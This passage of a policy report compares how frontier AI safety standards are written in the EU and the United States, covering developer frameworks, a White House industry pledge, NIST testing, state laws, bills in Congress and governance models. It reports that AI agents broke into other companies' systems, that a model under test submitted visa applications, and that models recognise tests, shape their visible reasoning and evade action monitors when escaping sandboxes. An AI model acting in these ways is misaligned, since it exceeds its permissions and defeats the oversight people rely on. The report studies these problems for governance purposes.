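### The two routes compared

| | Standards for high-risk systems | Code for general-purpose models |
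|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Who can block the text | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The Commission; companies can only refuse to sign |
| Time taken | 41 months from request to first citation | About 10 months from start to final text |
| Hazards | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, mostly for the provider to identify | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies |
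| Who sets the acceptable level | The provider, in the draft of EN 18286 | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
| Outside checks | The provider checks itself in most stand-alone uses | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and reports to the AI Office |
| Legal benefit | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption |

The Code was about four times as fast, but this overstates the advantage of using independent experts. They wrote one text for perhaps a few dozen companies, while JTC 21 has to write a whole set of standards for products as different as exam software and surgical robots. A harmonised standard must also be precise enough to shift the burden of proof onto the authorities. The chairs did have one clear procedural advantage, which was that they could settle arguments themselves without finding wording that national delegations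 would support.

The Code is also more specific than EN 18286 about the gravest dangers and gives outsiders a larger role in checking. This is partly because the models it covers are made by a few well-funded companies. Several had already published frameworks with similar elements, so the experts were partly writing down and tightening what leading developers already did. EN 18286 has to suit a ten-person company as well as a large one. Neither text sets a common limit on risk.

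The Commission may bring the two routes together by requesting harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 it had not done so. If it made the request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect in mid-2030. Until then, the Code is the EU's main detailed text for frontier AI. It has no regular committee cycle for updating it, and the Commission's AI Office would have to start a revision.

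## Who is writing frontier AI safety standards in the United States?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so no single committee or panel is responsible for writing detailed standards. Instead, AI companies, federal agencies and two states have written separate texts, and three larger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Almost none of these texts went through a consensus process like those at ASTM or ISO. NIST hopes its Zero Drafts will start such a process, but the drafts contain no safety requirements.

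### The developers' own frameworks

The companies that build the models have written the most detailed American texts about dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In a typical framework, the developer names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards it will apply once a model crosses it. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing the model.

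Such a threshold is a description, not a score, and the developer chooses the tests and decides whether the help they reveal is "meaningful".

A developer can also rewrite its own framework. In 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. A less careful competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standard, even if the two companies never served on a standards committee together. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but a revision in February 2026 dropped that unilateral promise.

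The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing these companies have to a standards body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 it published a series of technical reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports describe good practice, but members are not bound to follow it. The Forum is closer to a trade association than to UL because consumers, insurers and independent scientists have no vote in it.

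### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the agreement's four layers, and other reports describe them in more detail:

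- **Controls.** The companies will adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They will also work to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **Internal monitoring.** The staff who oversee the controls will have enough authority to do so.
- **Independent audits.** Outside auditors will assess whether the systems work as their designers intended.
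- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of each company's board will review reports on its progress.

The audit clause judges a model by whether it works as its designers intended, which is an odd test of safety. If a company deliberately builds a model that is expert in virology, and the model gives expert help to someone who would misuse it, the model may still be working as intended. An auditor would need a separate criterion to call it unsafe.

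Industry wrote the accord, though accounts differ on how many people were involved. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the accord himself. But Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' leaders had drafted the principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The process took about a week. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

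Nobody has the job of enforcing the agreement. President Trump, who also signed it, called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals can be good critics, as the competition that produced AES showed, but the entrants in that competition had published their designs, whereas Google cannot inspect OpenAI's internal controls. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, as agencies that could deal with bad actors. The omission matters because the commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, which may be the most direct legal way to enforce a pledge like this one.

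The government has since added some dates. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports what the companies will do as a result. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

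An outsider can check most of these dates, which is an improvement on the September text. But the companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for finishing the standards that the auditors might apply, and each company will write its own standards. There is no deadline for completing or publishing an audit. The controls are supposed to monitor "key areas", which nobody has fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. One company could include biological weapons and another could cover only hacking, and both would meet the January deadline.

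Zuckerberg described the agreement as "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

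The task force may eventually ask for more. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour, after an Anthropic model under test had reportedly submitted visa applications. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover threats to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. If it takes most of the 120 days, the companies will have to settle their first internal standards before they can read it.

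### NIST's framework and its AI centre

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. Under the framework's four functions, an organisation assigns responsibilities and sets policies ("govern"), works out where its AI system could cause harm ("map"), assesses those risks ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage"). A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests more than 200 actions.

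Like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the AI framework is voluntary and does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept. It advises organisations to stop developing or using an AI system that poses unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks. But each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable, as developers do under the European Code of Practice.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does more work on specific models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It writes voluntary guidance on testing, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before release. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested models using a common jailbreaking method. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

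That finding is much more precise than any the Risk Management Framework calls for. But it is a measurement, not a standard, because CAISI has not set a rate at which a company must hold a model back. The evaluation's readers cannot tell whether the government considers 8% good enough. CAISI could supply the test for a strong requirement, but Congress has not given it the power to impose requirements.

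### A classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, goes further by creating a classified threshold. It directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

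Compliance with the order is voluntary for developers. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period. In July the government was negotiating with the companies over release benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access at home and abroad. CBS News reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The companies the standards would apply to took part in the negotiations, but independent researchers could not read the resulting framework.

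The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, no outside expert can catch it. Suppose its benchmark consists mainly of well-known kinds of software flaw, and a new model is mediocre at finding those but excellent at finding new kinds. The model would fall below the threshold, and the office that chose the tasks would confirm that it did not need a review.

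Regulators often write rules and then apply them, as the FAA does for aircraft and the NSA's own centre did with the Orange Book. But those rules were public, so manufacturers and outside engineers could challenge them, which they can't do when the rules are secret. The NSA also has its own reasons to want early access to a model that is good at breaking into computers. The same conflict of missions made people distrust its cryptography standards.

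There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a published benchmark would show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train their models for the test. The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having federally funded research centres check it, since they already hold the necessary clearances and do not depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because a power company that the government turns down currently has no way of knowing why.

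### California and New York

Two states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report on each new model when they deploy it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

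California's law requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't name any specific standard. This is much weaker than incorporation by reference, because no particular text becomes binding. A company could cite NIST's Risk Management Framework and the Frontier Model Forum's reports, explain how it used them, and still choose its own thresholds. One advantage is that the law cannot tie developers to an outdated edition of a standard.

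SB 53 gives some force to the companies' own texts. A developer that breaks a promise about how it will protect its model weights can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes the Joint Commitment into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce that too. But the company can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it easier to see when a company lowers its standard, but does little to stop it. The $1 million maximum is also no more than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act.

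Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Lawyers have also started to cite the law in court. Duball describes a lawsuit over an incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The plaintiffs cite the law to argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying that its system acted autonomously.

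New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final law is stricter than California's in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, raises the penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The ban was vague, but it would have given a court grounds to rule that a company's chosen level of risk was too high. Under the final text, a developer can set a lenient threshold and comply by following it.

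### The texts compared

| Text | Who drafted it | Main content | Binding on developers? | Can an outsider check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Each developer | Capability thresholds and safeguards | Only through state law | Partly, from published reports |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Staff and member companies | Good practice for testing and safeguards | No | They set no duties to check |
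| Joint Commitment | Company leaders | Controls, monitoring, audits, board review | No | Some dates, but not the quality of the controls |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, after public comment | A process for managing risk | No | Hardly, because users set their own targets |
| CAISI's guidance and tests | NIST staff | Testing methods and results for particular models | No | Test results, where CAISI publishes them |
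| Executive Order 14409 | White House; security agencies write the benchmarks | Classified cyber threshold, up to 30 days' early access | No | No |
| SB 53 | California legislature; developers write the frameworks | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | Yes | Partly, by comparing conduct with the framework |
| RAISE Act | New York legislature and governor; developers write the frameworks | Similar, with faster incident reports | Yes, from 2027 | Partly, with a state office to help |

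The only binding texts in the table let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The government has not set a public limit on any dangerous capability. Its one threshold is the classified cyber benchmark, and crossing it leads to a request for early access, not a ban on release.

However, the government may have more influence than the "voluntary" label implies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal to require federal approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this is right, developers already wait for the government's agreement before releasing some models, although no published text requires it.

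### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

An earlier set of promises gives some evidence of how companies treat texts they are not required to follow. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside testers to look for dangerous behaviour, and scored all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024.

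The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Early signatories tended to score higher than later ones. This fits the idea that membership of an industry body encourages compliance, but it fits equally well with large AI developers having more safety staff and publishing more.

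The companies did worst on securing model weights. The three indicators for this commitment were whether a company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and limited which employees had access. The average score was 17%, or about 8 passes out of a possible 48. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the Joint Commitment.

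A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a careful company may keep its security measures private. Some signatories also build few models, so the commitment to protect weights had little relevance to them. The result is better evidence that outsiders could not verify the promise than that the companies broke it. The high scores can't show that the commitments worked either, because a company may already have been doing the same things.

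Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and allow the public to verify compliance. The Joint Commitment suits its signatories better than the 2023 text did, since there are only six, most of them leading model developers. It is more precise in that it adds deadlines, but it still does not define "key areas". It does poorly on public verification because the companies have not promised to publish their audits.

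In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, published a panel of experts' grades for eight developers' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+, and no company earned more than a D for its plans to prevent extreme harm from very advanced AI. The panel judged whether the practices were good enough, not whether companies had kept their commitments, so its grades can't show whether compliance has improved since 2024. They do suggest that a company can score well on keeping its commitments, as OpenAI did, while experts still consider its safeguards mediocre.

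### Three bills in Congress

Three bills pending in December 2026 would give the federal government much more power over AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who would write the safety standards and who would do the testing.

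The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have the government write the standards that models must meet. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test each model before the company used it internally or released it. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

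The SAFE AI Act also covers the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, and to keep to those limits. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The wording suggests that a company might propose its own limits. If so, the strength of the requirement would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject limits that were too generous.

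Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, so the regulator would make the decision but rely on private testers for much of the evidence. How well this worked would depend partly on who chose and paid the testers, since commercial scanning services were lenient with online shops under the card industry's rules.

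Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would presumably keep writing most of the detailed requirements. The regulator could still block a dangerous model, but it would have to judge each case without being able to point to a common standard that the developer had clearly failed to meet.

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably in six months. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill Obernolte introduced in July was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones on transparency,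 audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision and the other two bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Duball reported in September that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and the Joint Commitment served as a substitute. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make the threat of a law more credible, but they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed that month, most of its measures would not apply until July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately.

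## How far do these lessons carry over to frontier AI?

The older standards for stoves, ciphers and power grids tended to be strong when certain conditions held, so they suggest only that a standard for frontier AI should be strong if the same conditions hold. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the six most important conditions, which are a measurable hazard, many independent experts who can look for flaws in a draft, buyers or insurers who bear the losses, liability for harm, a regulator able to override the text, and enough time to revise it.

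### Can anyone measure the hazard?

OSHA could limit grain dust to an eighth of an inch because any inspector with a ruler can measure it. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to measure, because testers see only what the model does during the test. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It found that current oversight methods mostly work on today's systems but could degrade in more than 20 ways. One of these had already begun, with frontier models increasingly recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour.

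Overseers also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, but by December this method looked weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes also evaded a monitor more often when it saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these findings, reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

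The trend may continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what the chain contains. Better pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, improves reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain. The paper calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

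Users of DES could predict roughly how long a 56-bit key would stay secure. Nobody has a comparable forecast for chain-of-thought monitoring, so a standard that relies on it could stop working even if its text stays the same. A drafter could guard against this by requiring developers to test the monitor as well as the model. Suppose a standard requires the monitor to catch at least 190 of 200 planted violations. If it catches 194 with one model and 150 with the next, the developer must improve the monitor before relying on it again. But planted violations may be easier to catch than those a model commits by itself. The experts the institute interviewed also disagreed about a related method, which uses staged scenarios to tempt a model into misbehaving.

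### Who can attack a draft?

Any cryptographer could try to break the candidates for AES, but few outsiders can study a frontier model as closely, because a handful of companies hold the weights, the training data and most of the knowledge of how their models behave. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects that any body overseeing AI would have to recruit some of its experts from these companies, and that some recruits would still have a financial stake in them.

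By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, according to Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. The evaluators would assess risks in how the companies develop models as well as in how the models behave, and could publish their findings with only limited redactions.

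Such access could let evaluators find problems that a company's published reports leave out. But other experts would have to trust the evaluators wherever the company had redacted the evidence. The arrangement is closer to the Orange Book's evaluation teams than to the AES competition, because only a few approved people can see the full evidence.

Financial ties to AI companies complicate these reviewers' independence. Nguyen notes that the companies have often paid them for testing and have hired away their staff with higher pay and company shares. He proposes that the companies instead fund a separate nonprofit that would choose which evaluators to support.

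### Who pays for the harm?

Insurers backed strict fire standards, and card companies imposed strict rules on shops, because both would otherwise pay for the losses. Large buyers of AI have some of the same motive. Nguyen reports that business leaders want assurance that models are reliable, secure and controllable, and that banks, health-care companies and life sciences firms are among the largest customers. But a bank has much more reason to refuse a model that leaks its clients' records than one that could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because it would bear little of the loss from the weapon.

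Insurers could fill the gap only if they could price the risk. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others. An insurer that cannot estimate its losses may leave the market instead of writing a standard.

Courts could make developers bear more of the losses directly. Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but not if a customer misuses the model, just as telephone companies are not liable for fraud committed by telephone. Ball adds that few injury cases reach trial and set a precedent, and that victims receive only about half of the money paid out. But telephone and electricity companies are heavily regulated, as Ball acknowledges. Their protection from lawsuits therefore supports replacing liability with regulation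 rather than having neither.

### Can a regulator intervene in time?

The EU's AI Office has formal powers over frontier models. No American agency has comparable powers written for AI, but the government can evidently act. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A shutdown is a much cruder tool than FERC's power to send back an electricity standard, because it does not give developers a better standard to follow.

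AI meets the condition about time least well. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that cost $1 million when an ISO committee began work would cost about $1,000 after the 36 months that ISO allows. Ball also points out that thresholds based on training computation missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. He would therefore regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, so that rules would depend less on thresholds that go out of date.

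### Should industry or government lead?

Tews (2026) argues that industry should lead because agencies are too slow. The article, *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, was written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Its main example is Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations use Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws. The partners first asked for strict confidentiality. By May 2026 Anthropic had decided that keeping the findings secret was riskier than sharing them, and it let partners pass them to regulators, software maintainers and the public. Tews thinks a federal agency running the programme would still have been drafting its comments by then. Tews wants government to follow close behind industry, turn tested practice into standards and set minimum requirements.

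Glasswing shows that a company can change its rules quickly, but it is weak evidence that a company will write a strict rule against its own interests. Anthropic relaxed a confidentiality rule, which probably hurt its interests much less than delaying a profitable model would. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Joint Commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it, and Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* also calls for companies' decisions to serve the public interest. Tews's government floor partly addresses these concerns. But if standards must follow practice, the floor can hardly require more than companies already do. Critics found the same weakness in ACGIH's exposure limits, which often matched levels industry had already achieved.

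Nguyen wants enforceable standards and independent oversight, but not an agency that writes every requirement. Under this proposal, Congress would authorise a self-regulatory organisation, possibly under the Commerce Department, to set rules, certify evaluators and enforce standards on AI companies. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an earlier Council on Foreign Relations article that Nguyen co-wrote, discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

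The most serious objection to government leadership is political. Ball argues that a central regulator would give every profession threatened by AI a single place to lobby. Lawyers, for example, could press it to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal advice from a model. Congress might also underfund the regulator, as Ball says it did with the office that enforces chip export controls, despite bipartisan support. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

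A self-regulatory organisation would answer part of this objection if it raised its own money and chose its own staff, but it would bring back the problem of industry influence. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues that such organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Nguyen writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs the government's involvement, and he does not propose replacing public oversight. They therefore disagree mostly about how much power the public supervisor should keep.

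Under Ball's own plan, a government commission would license several private standard-setters with technical expertise and independence from industry. Each would publish its own standards and annually audit the developers it certified. Developers could choose which organisation to join, or join none. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball hopes competition among the standard-setters would produce better methods of oversight, such as automated monitoring.

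Developers might choose the most lenient organisation, as online shops could choose a lenient scanning service. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent organisation's licence, and every developer that organisation had certified would then lose its protection. A careful company would therefore have reason to avoid an organisation that was lax with others.

That threat becomes less credible if one organisation certifies most of the industry. Revoking its licence would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate, much as governments hesitate to let large banks fail. The plan also limits how demanding a standard can be. If a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year, it has reason to join for the legal protection if meeting the standard costs $40 million a year, but not if it costs $60 million. Ball expects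 certification to attract corporate customers too, which would raise the limit. Even so, the plan works best where developers already face a serious threat from the courts.

### RAND's four models

RAND studied security rules in other industries for a narrower purpose, to find ways to make AI developers protect their systems from theft, tampering and misuse. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) draws on those rules and 17 interviews to outline four governance models.

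| Model | How it would work | Main precedents | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that sets requirements, inspects developers and can fine or suspend them | Chemical plants, nuclear power | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security requirements before agencies can use their models | Cloud services and defence contractors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
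| Industry-led certification | A consortium writes standards, and outside auditors check members | Payment cards, the power grid | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence, test defences and help vet staff | Existing information-sharing, testing and vetting programmes | Low | Low | Low |

In the government-enforced model, requirements would rise with the amount of computation used in training. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to defend against foreign states, and government experts would try to break into their systems. Fines for the worst violations could start at $10 million, with another $5 million for each day the violation continued. The consortium would have much weaker penalties, mainly suspending a member's certificate and publicising its failure.

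The ratings are RAND's judgments, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little public data on the regimes' security to show which kind works best. Their precedents also give reasons to doubt some of the ratings. The chemical programme, a model for the "high" option, went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance. Its legal authority then expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. A government-enforced AI regime would deserve its high rating only while Congress kept it authorised and funded.

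The evidence against relying on companies' own assurances is stronger. The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, and a rule completed in 2024 now requires many contractors to get independent assessments. On the power grid, some companies did not fully follow NERC's standards when the standards were voluntary, and NERC itself lobbied for the authority to enforce them.

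Card companies enforced their rules through contracts, so payment cards don't support Mitch and colleagues' conclusion that even industry-led regimes depend on powers granted by government, though the grid does. Frontier AI has no obvious counterpart to a card network that shops cannot afford to leave. But it should be easier to oversee than most of the precedents, because only a few companies build frontier models. The federal office that enforces health-privacy rules has to oversee more than a million organisations, whereas an AI regulator could inspect every leading developer closely.

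### An illustration: the theft of model weights

The wording and numbers in this example are invented. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. One defence is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which gives the developer time to notice a theft. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 recommended security measures with existing standards and found that limits of this kind were among the gaps, so both government and industry drafters would have almost no existing text to build on.

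Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the model's ordinary answers take up 40 gigabytes a day. A limit of 50 gigabytes a day on outgoing data would leave a thief 10 gigabytes a day, so copying the weights would take 100 days. The drafter may not know the developer's ordinary traffic, so a developer that wanted a looser rule could exaggerate its needs and ask for 540 gigabytes a day, which would let a thief finish in two days.

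| Route | Likely wording | Who checks | Revision cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency writes a rule | "Outgoing data shall not exceed 50 gigabytes a day" | Government inspectors, who also try to break in | Several years for an amendment, longer if someone sues |
| An agency sets a condition of purchase | "Models that handle secret data shall run behind an approved limit" | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer, then the agency | The developer renews its approval every two years |
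| An agency writes the first draft and a standards body finishes it | "The developer shall set a limit proportionate to the risk and record its reasons" | An auditor, if a law or customer requires one | Up to three years to write, then a review within five |
| An industry consortium writes a standard | "Outgoing data shall not exceed 200 gigabytes a day, unless the developer uses an equivalent control" | An auditor accredited by the consortium | Perhaps every year |
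| A licensed private body writes a standard | "Software shall monitor outgoing data continuously and stop it at 80 gigabytes a day" | The private body, at least once a year | Whenever the body chooses |

These wordings are based on how similar drafters usually write. An agency needs a number that its inspectors can enforce, and a consortium needs terms that companies are willing to join under. ETSI's AI standard already uses "proportionate" for the protection of weights. A thief would need 100 days to steal the weights under the agency's limit, 25 under the licensed body's and about six under the consortium's. The standards body's text would allow any of these limits. The purchasing condition could be as strict as the agency's rule, but a developer could avoid it by not selling models for secret work.

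The agency's rule would also be the first to cause problems when the technology changed. If ordinary traffic tripled to 120 gigabytes a day, the developer would have to break the rule or turn customers away. If the developer shrank the weights to 250 gigabytes, a thief could copy them in only 25 days. A better rule would limit each day's outgoing data to ordinary traffic plus 1% of the size of the weights. Copying the weights would then take 100 days, however large the model became. An inspector would need the developer's traffic records to enforce this rule. A regulator could demand those records by law, but a consortium could get them only from companies that had agreed to join.
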